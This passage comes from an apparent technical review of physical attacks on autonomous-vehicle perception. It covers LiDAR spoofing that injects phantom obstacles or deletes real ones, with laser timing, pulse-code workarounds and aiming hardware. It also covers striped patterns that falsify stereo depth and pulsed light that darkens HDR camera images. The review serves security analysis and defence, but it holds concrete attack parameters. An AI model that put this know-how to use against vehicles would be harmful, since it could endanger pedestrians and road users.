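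The attack needed so few points partly because the grid discards much of the height information. Apollo merged the fake points with reflections from the road surface, and one phantom made of 20 fake points was detected as an obstacle with 283 points. A 60-point pattern computed for one frame still worked more than 75% of the time, on average, over the next 15 frames, or about 1.5 seconds. That is ample time for a tracker with the thresholds described earlier to confirm a phantom.

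Attackers soon stopped needing to know the network's internals. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) used up to 200 points to place a phantom vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. The points imitated the sparse returns from a distant or partly hidden car. A detector has to recognise such cars from little data, so it can mistake the same pattern for a nearby car.

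### Hard braking and a car that stays at the lights

Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested two consequences in Apollo's Sim-control, a simulator that replays recorded sensor data and shows the driving software's decisions. In the first test, a phantom obstacle appeared in front of a vehicle moving at 43 kilometres per hour, and the vehicle stopped within one second. Apollo can overtake obstacles, but not when they are this close.

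The test shows that the planner commanded an emergency stop, but not how a real car would have behaved. Stopping from that speed in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Sim-control has no physics engine, and its vehicle does exactly what the planner commands. The simulation also had no traffic behind the vehicle, so the rear-end collisions that the researchers warn of are plausible but were not tested.

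In the second test, the phantom appeared in front of a vehicle waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, the vehicle did not move. By default, Apollo steers around a stationary obstacle only if it has at least 15 metres to do so, and the phantom was much closer.

Keeping a waiting car stopped is also the easier attack, since the sensor is stationary and the attacker can keep the laser on it for as long as necessary. However, the experiment did not test the attack from end to end. The researchers fired the laser at a 16-laser sensor in a laboratory and used software to combine the results with road data from a 64-laser sensor. They acknowledged that they had not shown that anyone could aim at a LiDAR on a moving car.

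### Making a real object disappear

Other researchers have hidden objects from LiDAR by giving them unusual shapes, which can also hide them from the camera, or by simulating extra laser points around them to confuse the detector. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found a way to delete an object's points before the detector receives them.

LiDARs and driving software discard points very close to the sensor, usually within a metre, because they tend to be inaccurate and some are reflections from the vehicle's own roof. An attacker can send bright fake echoes that appear to come from inside this zone. The sensor records them in place of the real echoes, and the software then deletes them, leaving no points in that direction. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detection network or arrange the fake points in a particular shape. The method worked even when the LiDAR recorded two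 returns per shot.

With the laser 2.5 metres from a stationary VLP-16 indoors, the team reliably removed every point across an angle of 45 degrees. At 80 points per degree, that is about 3,600 points, against the 60 of three years earlier. The width hidden at a distance *d* by an attack angle θ is

2 × *d* × sin(θ / 2)

so 5 degrees hides a strip about 0.9 metres wide at 10 metres, enough for a pedestrian.

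The researchers measured the effect on detectors by deleting points from recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 metres away, in KITTI, a public collection of driving data. Apollo's confidence fell below its detection threshold at an attack angle of 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 for vehicles. For PointPillars, another widely used LiDAR detector, the figures were 2 and 6 degrees. Both detectors failed well before the whole object was removed, which took 8 degrees for a pedestrian and 24 for a vehicle. Three models that combine camera and LiDAR data did little better. At 4 degrees, their detection rates for pedestrians fell from 63–80% to 4%.

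Removal with a real laser also worked outdoors at up to 10 metres, the greatest distance tested, though it worked less well in daylight and as distance increased. In one test, a pedestrian walked past the front of a parked vehicle, and all the pedestrian's points vanished inside the attacked sector. In another, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a traffic cone at about 5 kilometres per hour, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time.

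The collisions happened only in simulation, where a vehicle running Apollo accelerated to 32 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian or a stationary car at a crossing. The researchers assumed that the attack deleted every point in its sector. The vehicle could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive. Once the obstacle reappears, a vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*² / (2*a*) to stop. At 32 kilometres per hour, this is about 12 metres with the gentle deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared used in the stop-sign tests, and about 7 metres with 6 metres per second squared.

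### Timing randomisation and pulse coding

Both attacks depended on the regular firing of the VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested how far the results extend to other sensors, using nine popular LiDARs from two generations and three types of detector trained on five datasets. Many newer LiDARs have features that prevent interference from LiDARs on neighbouring vehicles. These features also hinder attackers, although manufacturers did not design them for security.

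*Timing randomisation* varies when the LiDAR fires each laser pulse. An attacker who times a fake echo for the expected pulse therefore sends it with the wrong delay, and an error of 67 nanoseconds moves the fake point by 10 metres. These errors break up a shaped phantom object into scattered points.

*Pulse coding*, or pulse fingerprinting, lets a sensor distinguish its own pulses from other light. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but some sensors send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and appear to accept only echoes with the same gap.

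*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, reports that the two features make it hard to inject a chosen pattern of points. They protect less well against removal, because the attacker only has to move points off the object and does not have to control where they go. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues introduced a removal attack, called high-frequency removal, that needs no synchronisation with the sensor. The laser fires so rapidly that some of its pulses reach the sensor every time it waits for an echo, and points at random distances replace the real ones. The attack hid five cars from the detector and defeated timing randomisation.

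Pulse coding held up much better, and the attack succeeded against it only 2.1% of the time. The follow-up by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, gives a simple model of why it succeeded at all. Suppose that the sensor tolerates an error of up to τ in the gap between pulses, and that the attacker's pulses are a time *T* apart. In the ideal case, the chance that two of them match the code is

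min(1, τ / *T*)

One attempt in ten succeeds if *T* is ten times τ, and every attempt succeeds if *T* is no longer than τ. An attacker can fire faster to raise the success rate, but this overheats the laser and dims its pulses, which have to be brighter than the real echo.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues got around the limit by firing at the higher rate only while the LiDAR scans the object they want to hide, which lets the laser cool down the rest of the time. The attacker must know roughly where the sensor is in its rotation. Indoors, the method removed all points from a 20-degree sector on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the Hesai XT32, both coded sensors. Constant firing had removed at most about 20% on either. Outdoors, the method hid a parked car from an XT32 for 15 seconds with a 98% success rate. A third coded sensor, the Livox Mid-360, had such a simple code that constant firing was enough.

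Pulse coding still limits how much an attacker can hide. Widening the sector to 60 degrees reduced the share of points removed on the XT32 to 38%. A more complicated code would be harder to match, but it would need more pulses. This would require either more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or less power per pulse, which would shorten the range.

Publications from 2026 also suggest that removal attacks are harder to defend against than injection attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an injection attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its own position. According to the paper, the attack requires a known scan pattern and should work less well on sensors with timing randomisation or pulse codes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), which addresses removal, cites earlier experiments as evidence that no existing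 feature reliably prevents missed pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a LiDAR chip meant to prevent such failures. The paper assumes that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random parameters used for each shot.

### Keeping a laser on a moving sensor

Tests on a parked vehicle leave out the hardest part of the attack, which is keeping the laser on a small sensor on the roof of an approaching vehicle. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree makes the laser miss by 1.7 metres.

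As the vehicle approaches, the attacker can aim the laser less precisely but must turn it faster. If the laser is 2 metres to the side of the path of a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the direction to the vehicle changes by about 0.2 degrees per second at a distance of 100 metres, 5 at 20 metres, and 18 at 10 metres. As with stop signs, hiding an object is harder than creating one, because the laser has to stay on target through many frames in a row.

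Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed their laser with a camera that recognised the LiDAR by its appearance. When Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested that approach, it worked at 5 metres but failed completely at 10, because the LiDAR was too small in the image. They instead tracked the infrared light that a LiDAR must emit, and used a much wider laser beam that tolerates small aiming errors. Their system could follow a vehicle from 110 metres away. It cost about $14,000, including laboratory instruments, and assumes a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height.

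Attacks that depend on the sensor's timing are also harder from a distance. A LiDAR's beams spread apart as they travel, so few of them reach a distant receiver, and the attacker sometimes misses the signal. Constant firing avoids this problem because it doesn't require detecting the signal.

### Attacks at 60 kilometres per hour

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested their system on a private road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof, but no driving software in control, approached a pedestrian who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The laser was 10 metres beyond the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour.

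The researchers also tried constant firing on the Livox Horizon, one of the newer LiDARs. At 60 kilometres per hour, the attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time at distances of 30 to 70 metres and 96% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour, which implies hard braking at about 7 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, a vehicle would need about 41 metres. At either braking rate, the attack hid the pedestrian over nearly all of the stretch where the vehicle would have had to start braking.

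The evidence is weaker for the AT128, which has pulse coding. At 60 kilometres per hour, the attack's reported success rate was 100% beyond 40 metres, 87% between 30 and 40, and 50% between 20 and 30. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to missed timing signals. But even without an attack, the detector they used with this sensor found the pedestrian only 53% of the time between 30 and 40 metres and 49% between 20 and 30. If "success" means only that the detector did not report the pedestrian, the laser made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 metres. Its effect is clear only beyond 30 metres, so a vehicle that brakes hard might still have stopped in time.

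The injection tests used the Velodyne VLP-32c, which fires in a predictable pattern, and placed a phantom wall at a fixed point on the road. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the wall averaged about 250 points at a distance of 50 to 60 metres and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres.

### A vehicle that reacts

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues installed the VLP-32c on a test vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, to find out how the vehicle would respond to spoofing. They report that this was the first test of LiDAR spoofing on a vehicle controlled by driving software. The table shows how much of each main study involved a real laser.

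| Study | With a real laser | With synthesised data or in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cao, Zhou and colleagues | Adding about 60 reliable points to a stationary sensor indoors | Detection of the phantom, hard braking, freezing at a traffic light |
| Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Removing points indoors, outdoors and from a car at 5 km/h | Most detector tests, all tests of camera-LiDAR fusion, all collisions |
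| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | Attacks on nine LiDARs at up to 10 metres, including the removal of five cars | Effects on driving |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | Both attacks at up to 60 km/h, a collision at 5 km/h, a stop at 15 km/h | No vehicle-level results |

For the removal test, the researchers placed an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the dummy. During the attack, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 kilometres per hour, a limit the researchers set to avoid damage. In the injection test, the attack added a phantom wall to the LiDAR data while the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 kilometres per hour, the fastest the site allowed. The vehicle stopped and stayed still for the rest of the attack.

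These two closed-loop tests confirm that the same equipment can cause a collision or immobilise a vehicle. The low speed of the removal test made aiming easier but required a longer attack. At 5 kilometres per hour, a vehicle can stop within about 30 centimetres, so the dummy had to stay hidden almost until contact.

However, the sensor and software favoured the attacker. The VLP-32c lacks the timing randomisation that would have prevented the phantom wall. Autoware detected obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points rather than using a neural network, and it had no camera data to check the result against. The high-speed removal tests used newer sensors but no driving software, and no published test combines the two. The researchers notified companies that use LiDAR in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and noted that robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

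High-frequency removal is also hard to classify as an attack on either integrity or component availability. The sensor still delivers data on time, but the attack fills part of it with random points, which makes the output from that direction useless. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues compare the effect to jamming and recommend that vehicles check whether the LiDAR is working and slow down if it isn't. Such a check could prevent a collision, but it might also let an attacker trigger a safe stop. Spoofed points can also slow LiDAR detection, as in one of the latency attacks that Zhang and colleagues list.

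## Striped patterns that falsify stereo depth

A vehicle can also measure distance without a laser, by comparing the pictures from two side-by-side cameras. These stereo cameras cost less than LiDAR, and cars, drones and ground robots all use them. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, report that a simple repeating pattern on an obstacle can make a stereo camera place the obstacle many metres too near or too far. The attacker can use plain stripes, without any electronics or optimisation against a neural network.

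This is also an integrity attack. The system reports a real obstacle in the wrong place, so the obstacle is neither a phantom nor strictly hidden, but the effect on the planner can be much the same.

### Distance from the offset between two images

An object close to a stereo camera appears in noticeably different positions in the left and right pictures, and a distant object appears in almost the same position in both. The distance *Z* follows from this offset:

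*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the two cameras and *d* the offset in pixels, which researchers call the disparity. *DepthWorld* (2026), a paper on robot arms, uses the same formula for the ZED 2, a commercial stereo camera, and takes *f* and *B* from the factory calibration. That leaves *d* as the only quantity the software has to find anew for each pixel, so any mistake in matching the two pictures becomes a mistake in distance.

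Suppose *f* is 700 pixels and *B* is 12 centimetres, so *f* × *B* is 84 pixel-metres. An object at 10 metres then has an offset of 8.4 pixels. If the software finds an offset that is 4 pixels too small, it places the object at 84 / 4.4, or about 19.1 metres, which is 9.1 metres too far. If the offset is 4 pixels too large, it places the object at 84 / 12.4, or about 6.8 metres, which is 3.2 metres too close.

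Offset errors also matter more at long range, where offsets are small. An offset one pixel too small adds about 0.3 metres to the estimated distance of an object at 5 metres, 1.4 metres at 10, and 6.3 metres at 20.

### Several matches that look equally good

To find the offset, the software first aligns the two pictures so that each point in the scene lies on the same row in both. The simplest method, block matching (BM), takes a small block of pixels from one picture, compares it with blocks along the same row of the other, and picks the most similar. This works well on a surface with irregular detail, where only one block is a close match.

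On evenly spaced vertical stripes, the block looks right again each time it moves by one full stripe cycle. If a cycle is 4 pixels wide in the picture, an object at 10 metres offers these matches, among others:

| Offset in pixels | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 210 m |
| 4.4 | 19.1 m |
| **8.4 (correct)** | **10 m** |
| 12.4 | 6.8 m |
| 16.4 | 5.1 m |

Blank surfaces also cause errors, but more visible ones. According to *DepthWorld*, classical matching fails on tabletops with little texture and leaves holes in the depth map. Stripes have plenty of texture, so the software may well return a distance instead of leaving a hole.

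In practice, the matches differ slightly. If they were exactly equal, the choice between them would be arbitrary and an attacker could not control it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can affect the match the software selects.

Sampling can make a wrong match fit better than the correct one. Block matching normally tries whole-pixel offsets first and refines the result afterwards. In the example, the correct offset is 8.4 pixels, so the nearest candidate, 8, is off by 0.4 pixels. If the stripes instead repeat every 3.6 pixels, the next match is at exactly 12 pixels and fits perfectly. The software therefore selects 12 and puts the object at 7 metres.

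The wrong match's advantage is easily lost, because both the offset and the width of the stripes grow as the vehicle approaches. At 9 metres, the correct match and the wrong one would each be misaligned by a third of a pixel, so neither would fit better. At 8 metres, the wrong match would again fit perfectly. In this simplified model, a fixed pattern would produce an error that comes and goes as the vehicle approaches.

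Calibration has a similar influence. *Stereo Matching in the Presence of Sub-Pixel Calibration Errors*, published in 2009, showed that errors of a quarter of a pixel are "severely amplified on certain structures", and gave an example from driver assistance. On an ordinary surface at 10 metres, an error of that size would shift the distance in the worked example by only about 30 centimetres. According to the same paper, temperature changes and vibration make it very hard to keep a camera's calibration stable. Cars are exposed to a lot of both.

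More elaborate methods reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Semi-global block matching (SGBM) favours smooth surfaces by adding a penalty wherever neighbouring pixels have different offsets. But a whole patch of stripes can shift together, and the penalty then applies only at the patch's edges. If the wrong match fits slightly better at every pixel inside the patch, those small improvements can add up to more than the penalty.

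Neural networks for stereo depth compare learned features instead of raw pixels, but most still score a range of possible offsets. Repeated stripes produce repeated features, so several offsets can score well. Some of these networks output an average of the candidate offsets, weighted by their scores. With equal weights on 8.4 and 12.4 pixels, such a network would output 10.4 pixels, or 8.1 metres, which matches neither candidate.

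Repetitive patterns can falsify stereo depth even without an attacker. A user of OAK-D stereo cameras reported in a post on the manufacturer's forum, *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, that robots had judged the grilles of a fridge and a door to be much closer than they were.

### From light beams and optimised patches to plain stripes

Earlier attackers also exploited false matches, but with more effort. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two projectors, and each left a patch of glare in both pictures. The software matched one projector's glare in the left picture with the other's in the right. Depending on the pairing, this created either a false object near the camera, even with the projectors 9 metres away, or a false depth that merged into the background.

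Other researchers optimised printed textures against neural networks. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that makes a car blend into the background of the depth map. Despite the title, the physical test used a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale. The researchers photographed it with two phones to collect 300 stereo pairs.

Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* (2025) that repeated optimised textures worked well in digital tests but poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which created stripes, made the patches much more effective. The striped patches also fooled a commercial Intel RealSense camera. The attack still optimised both the stripes and the texture between them.

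*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for effective types of pattern instead of optimising patches pixel by pixel. The patch chosen for the road test had sharp, repeated blocks with many gaps. A ground robot with cameras at the height of an SUV's drove towards this patch and an optimised one, stopped 2 metres away, and recorded about 144 stereo pairs per test. The researchers had no LiDAR to measure the true distances, so they used computed offsets as their reference.

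These three tests of printed patterns support the claim that a physical pattern can corrupt a depth map. None of them involved a vehicle that reacted to the false depth, so they leave open whether a car would brake or crash.

### Eight systems and one driving test

Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns and tested them on eight systems:

- two classical algorithms, BM and SGBM
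- three neural models, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR data
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team that included researchers from two Japanese universities found the same basic vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and AI models they tested. A small pattern in the right place can be enough to exploit it.

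On the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer. The matching error needed for such a shift depends on the obstacle's true distance. With the camera in the worked example, making an obstacle at 10 metres appear to be at 30 takes an error of 5.6 pixels, but making one at 20 metres appear to be at 40 takes only 2.1. The paper's abstract doesn't give the obstacles' true distances or separate results for the other seven systems.

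The stereo-LiDAR model was vulnerable even though LiDAR measures distance independently of the stripes. Such a model can still make errors if it relies on the stereo estimate where laser points are sparse, but the abstract does not establish whether this happened here.

The most direct evidence about driving comes from a test at the university's autonomous vehicle facility. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a system described in the abstract as "a popular autonomous driving framework". The test used an electronic projector, so it does not show that a printed pattern would have the same effect on the road.

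The published descriptions also do not establish whether the software fully controlled any test vehicle. The abstract places the test in "a driving setting", and the university's account mentions a real vehicle and real sensors. The framework may have applied the brakes itself, or it may only have issued the command while a person drove. The descriptions therefore support only the claim that a physical pattern led driving software to decide on an emergency stop.

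The results at up to 40 kilometres per hour come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attack relies partly on camera calibration, and simulated cameras have no calibration error unless researchers add it. The value of these results therefore depends in part on how accurately the team modelled the cameras.

| Setting | Reported result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ZED2 camera | Obstacles up to 20 m farther or 12 m closer | Starting distances and typical errors |
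| Physical driving setting, projected pattern | Emergency braking after a half-second attack | Whether the software controlled the vehicle |
| CARLA simulation | Attack feasible at up to 40 km/h | Realism of the simulated cameras |

### Too far and too close

An obstacle that seems too far away can make a vehicle brake too late. At 40 kilometres per hour, a vehicle that decelerates at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop, so it might start to brake when the estimated distance falls to 18 metres. If stripes make every distance appear 1.9 times as large as it is, as in the example of an object 10 metres away that appears to be 19.1 metres away, the vehicle starts to brake only 9.5 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 28 kilometres per hour. Even if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at about 11 kilometres per hour.

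The attacker has to keep up the deception until the vehicle can no longer stop in time. In this example, the vehicle takes about 0.7 seconds to travel from the point where it should start braking gently to the last point where braking harder would still avoid the collision. A few correct depth estimates during that time might let it stop in time.

An obstacle that seems too close has the opposite effect. Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that emergency braking systems calculate distances and predict collisions. If a car ahead at a safe distance suddenly appears much nearer, the system may predict a collision that isn't going to happen. Stopping unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind, as Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out.

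The sudden change in estimated distance may matter more than the size of the error. Many braking systems estimate the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If both come from the same stereo camera and the pattern makes every distance 1.9 times too large, the closing speed is also 1.9 times too large and the errors cancel. A system relying only on this ratio would still brake in time. But when a pattern appears and the estimate drops from 10 to 6.8 metres within half a second, the gap seems to be closing at about 6.5 metres per second, with a collision one second away. This could explain why such a brief attack triggered emergency braking.

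Half a second is also longer than the 0.2 seconds a typical tracker needs to confirm a new object, so the tracker could accept a displaced part of a vehicle as a separate obstacle. As with traffic signs and LiDAR, the effect doesn't have to last as long to cause a false alarm as it does to hide a danger. Consistent with this, the reported physical test caused braking, and neither the abstract nor the university's account describes a real collision with an obstacle that seemed too far away.

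To cause a lasting loss of availability rather than a single emergency stop, the pattern would have to keep the path ahead looking blocked. The half-second test did not show whether it could, and a pattern on the back of a moving car would move away with the car.

A car that measures distance by both radar and camera may also react differently, because stripes do not affect radar's distance measurements. Mihalascu notes that emergency braking can rely on a camera, radar, or both.

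### A defence based on similarity scores

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences did not stop the attack. They propose detecting and suppressing the false depths while the stereo system runs, using the similarity scores it already calculates when it compares candidate matches. One offset usually scores much better than the rest on an ordinary surface, but on stripes several offsets at regular intervals score almost equally well, which is a sign that the best score cannot be trusted.

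The researchers changed the software for classical algorithms so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids selecting the wrong depth. For neural networks, they modified the models themselves. Rampazzi contrasts this with training a network on more examples of troublesome patterns, which would not remove the cause of the ambiguity.

The idea of treating repetitive structures separately predates the attack. *Stereo Matching in the Presence of Sub-Pixel Calibration Errors* proposed a filter that removes the critical structures from the images before matching. The newer defence acts on the scores instead, so in principle it can leave the images unchanged.

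Neither the abstract nor the university's account gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, or the effect on ordinary depth accuracy, so it is unclear how well the defence works. They also don't cover how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it and varies the stripes just enough to make one wrong match stand out.

A more basic difficulty is that the software can tell from several equal scores that the match is ambiguous, but not which match is right. It might recover the distance from the unstriped edges of the object, from earlier frames or from another sensor. If it can't, it has to leave a gap in the depth map. A vehicle that treats such gaps as free space could miss the obstacle, but one that treats them as obstacles could brake for fences and grilles.

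## Pulsed light that makes camera images unusable

A bright light aimed at a camera can make its images show almost nothing, even though the camera still delivers them on schedule. The detector also runs on time, but it receives little it can use. This is an attack on component availability, with the camera as the failed component. In the detector's output, the same attack can look like a loss of integrity, because the detector returns an empty list of objects for a black image, just as it does for an empty road.

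### Exposure and the early blinding attacks

Each pixel on a camera's sensor collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and then records how much it collected. A pixel that fills up before the exposure ends is saturated, and it records white however much more light arrives. An exposure short enough to prevent this may leave the darker parts of the scene black. Automatic exposure control balances these two problems by measuring the brightness of recent frames and adjusting the exposure of the next ones.

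A blinding attack sends more light into a camera than the camera can compensate for. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and Feiri (2015) took attacks that earlier work had only listed as possible and tried them on real vehicle sensors. One early target was the MobilEye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera on the windscreen of an ordinary car. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), a quick burst of laser light blinded the camera almost completely, and it never recovered. LED lamps also blinded it, but it recovered after a little more than five seconds.

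Automatic exposure helps against a steady light because the camera can settle on a shorter exposure, but it also makes a second attack possible. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how an attacker can keep switching a light on and off so that the exposure control never settles. Each adjustment typically takes one to six seconds, during which the vehicle cannot detect objects. At 30 miles per hour, the vehicle travels 13 to 80 metres in that time. A typical tracker deletes an object after two seconds without a detection.

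Short range was the main weakness of these attacks. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that LEDs can blind a camera only in the dark and from within a few metres. The paper says the power needed grows exponentially with distance, but for a beam that spreads out, it usually grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance takes four times the power. Lasers reach farther but are harder to aim.

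Other attacks rely on timing more than on brightness. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row, so a flickering light brightens some rows and not others. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses flickering LEDs to put stripes on traffic signs in the captured image. A coloured stripe over a traffic light can make red look green. These attacks leave the image usable but make part of its content false.

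### How merging exposures goes wrong

Newer cameras depend less on choosing one exposure. In high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, the camera takes several pictures of the same scene in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright parts and long ones for the dark parts, and merges them. This can help against blinding. In a laser test by Kühr and colleagues (2024), a detector found a stop sign only when the camera used HDR.

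The merging only works if the light stays the same from one exposure to the next. Flickering LED lamps can break this condition by accident. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) break it deliberately with FLASH, an attack that points a pulsed light at the camera so that some exposures receive much more of it than others. The attacker does not need to know how the camera merges its exposures or to synchronise the pulses exactly with them.

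It seems odd that extra light should make a picture darker. The researchers explain it with a standard merging method, which divides each exposure's reading by its duration to estimate how bright the scene is, then averages the estimates:

*Ê* = Σ *w*ⱼ (*I*ⱼ / *T*ⱼ) / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *I*ⱼ is a pixel's reading in exposure *j*, *T*ⱼ the duration of that exposure and *w*ⱼ its weight. Suppose that the true brightness is 10, that three exposures have equal weight, and that the pulses raise the apparent brightness in the longest one to 100. The merged estimate is (10 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 40. The camera then has to squeeze the result into the range of an ordinary image, a step known as tone mapping. If it scales the whole picture down by a factor of four to fit, everything the light did not reach comes out at a quarter of its proper brightness.

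Many methods for merging exposures ignore saturated pixels, which can also make the image dark. One published sensor design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, so the longest collects 88% of the light. If the pulses saturate that exposure and the camera discards it, only 12% of the light remains to form the image, which may be too little to show anything at night. Other methods weight each pixel by its contrast and by how well exposed it is. Pulses distort those weights, which reduces the contrast between objects and their background.

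FLASH should not work directly on sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same time, such as those with two light-sensitive areas in every pixel, because there is no gap between exposures in which the light could change.

### Seven cameras on a test bench

Domeke and colleagues tested eight cameras, but only one belongs to a driving system. The other seven were indoors in low light, two metres from the light source. The researchers compared FLASH with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with a light that flashed at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under each of the other two lights.

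| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera, Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

The effects in the first two rows look dramatic partly because both are measured against a scene that another lamp has already brightened. In one set of Wyze pictures, the median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. The attacked picture was therefore 87% darker than under steady light but only about 20% darker than the ordinary night scene. On the iPhone, half the frames went dark and the others were much brighter than under steady light. A tracker might cope with such intermittent misses.

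HDR merging may not be the cause in every camera. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, yet between 27% and 30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness. The researchers accept that strong light can disturb a camera without HDR, and they base their argument on the more extreme failures, which occurred mostly in other models. Outsiders cannot confirm that merging caused those failures, because manufacturers do not reveal how the commercial cameras merge their exposures.

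Pulsed light did not darken the pictures from several cameras. The Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera produced much brighter pictures than under steady light. The onn camera's picture kept nearly its normal overall brightness, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 49%, a change that a check on average brightness would not detect.

### Distance and ambient light

In simulation, the light darkened the image most at about 2 metres, and the effect dropped sharply beyond 10 metres. The attack also required darkness. At 4 metres, raising the light's power tenfold increased the loss of brightness at night from 15% to 80%, but in daylight the image changed by less than 4% at any power.

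Tests on two real cameras showed the same trend. On the iPhone, FLASH changed the median brightness by 61 units at 2 metres and 13 units at 8 metres. The change was 60 units in total darkness, but only 6 units, and in the opposite direction, at 27 lux, roughly the light on a well-lit street. These medians suggest that street lighting alone would weaken the attack considerably, although they may not reflect a minority of very dark frames.

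Ten metres is a short distance for a moving car. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes gently has to start about 26 metres from a hazard, well before a lamp beside the hazard has much effect. It would cover the last 10 metres in about three quarters of a second, which is too short for a typical tracker to delete the hazard. As tested, the attack looks more relevant to a stationary or slow-moving vehicle, unless the light travels with the car.

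### A parked car with openpilot

The eighth camera was in a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot. Domeke and colleagues parked a car outdoors, put the light 3 metres directly in front of the camera and placed a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign or a pedestrian in view.

The attack affected the cone most. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around it lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. In the median frame, though, the same area was more than three times as bright as normal. The sign and the pedestrian never darkened, and by the researchers' measure their contrast with the background increased. The attack added glare to those scenes, and in the pedestrian trial it also added a dark horizontal band that hid part of the road.

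On openpilot's display, a green path normally marks a clear road and a red one a blocked road. With an object in view and no attack, the path was red. Under FLASH, the display showed no path. This is the study's closest evidence of an effect on driving, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers could not see what openpilot's perception or planning was doing. The lamp was also off in the comparison trials, so a steady lamp 3 metres from the lens might have made the path disappear too.

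They also did not run a detector on the recorded images, and they state that the test does not show that object detection, planning or vehicle control would fail. Evidence that flashing lights disturb detectors comes instead from emergency vehicles. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that the lights on these vehicles make a detector's confidence that it has detected the vehicle fluctuate, especially in low light, and that the problem affects several leading detectors and commercial driver-assistance systems.

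There is no closed-loop evidence for FLASH because the car never moved. The nearest physical experiment is in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), in which researchers aimed a laser at the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle, while it drove itself. They wanted to degrade its obstacle detection and braking and collect data for an intrusion detector. Aiming a laser at a depth camera is a different attack from FLASH, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a full-size car would respond to pulsed light.

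### Failures a vehicle can recognise

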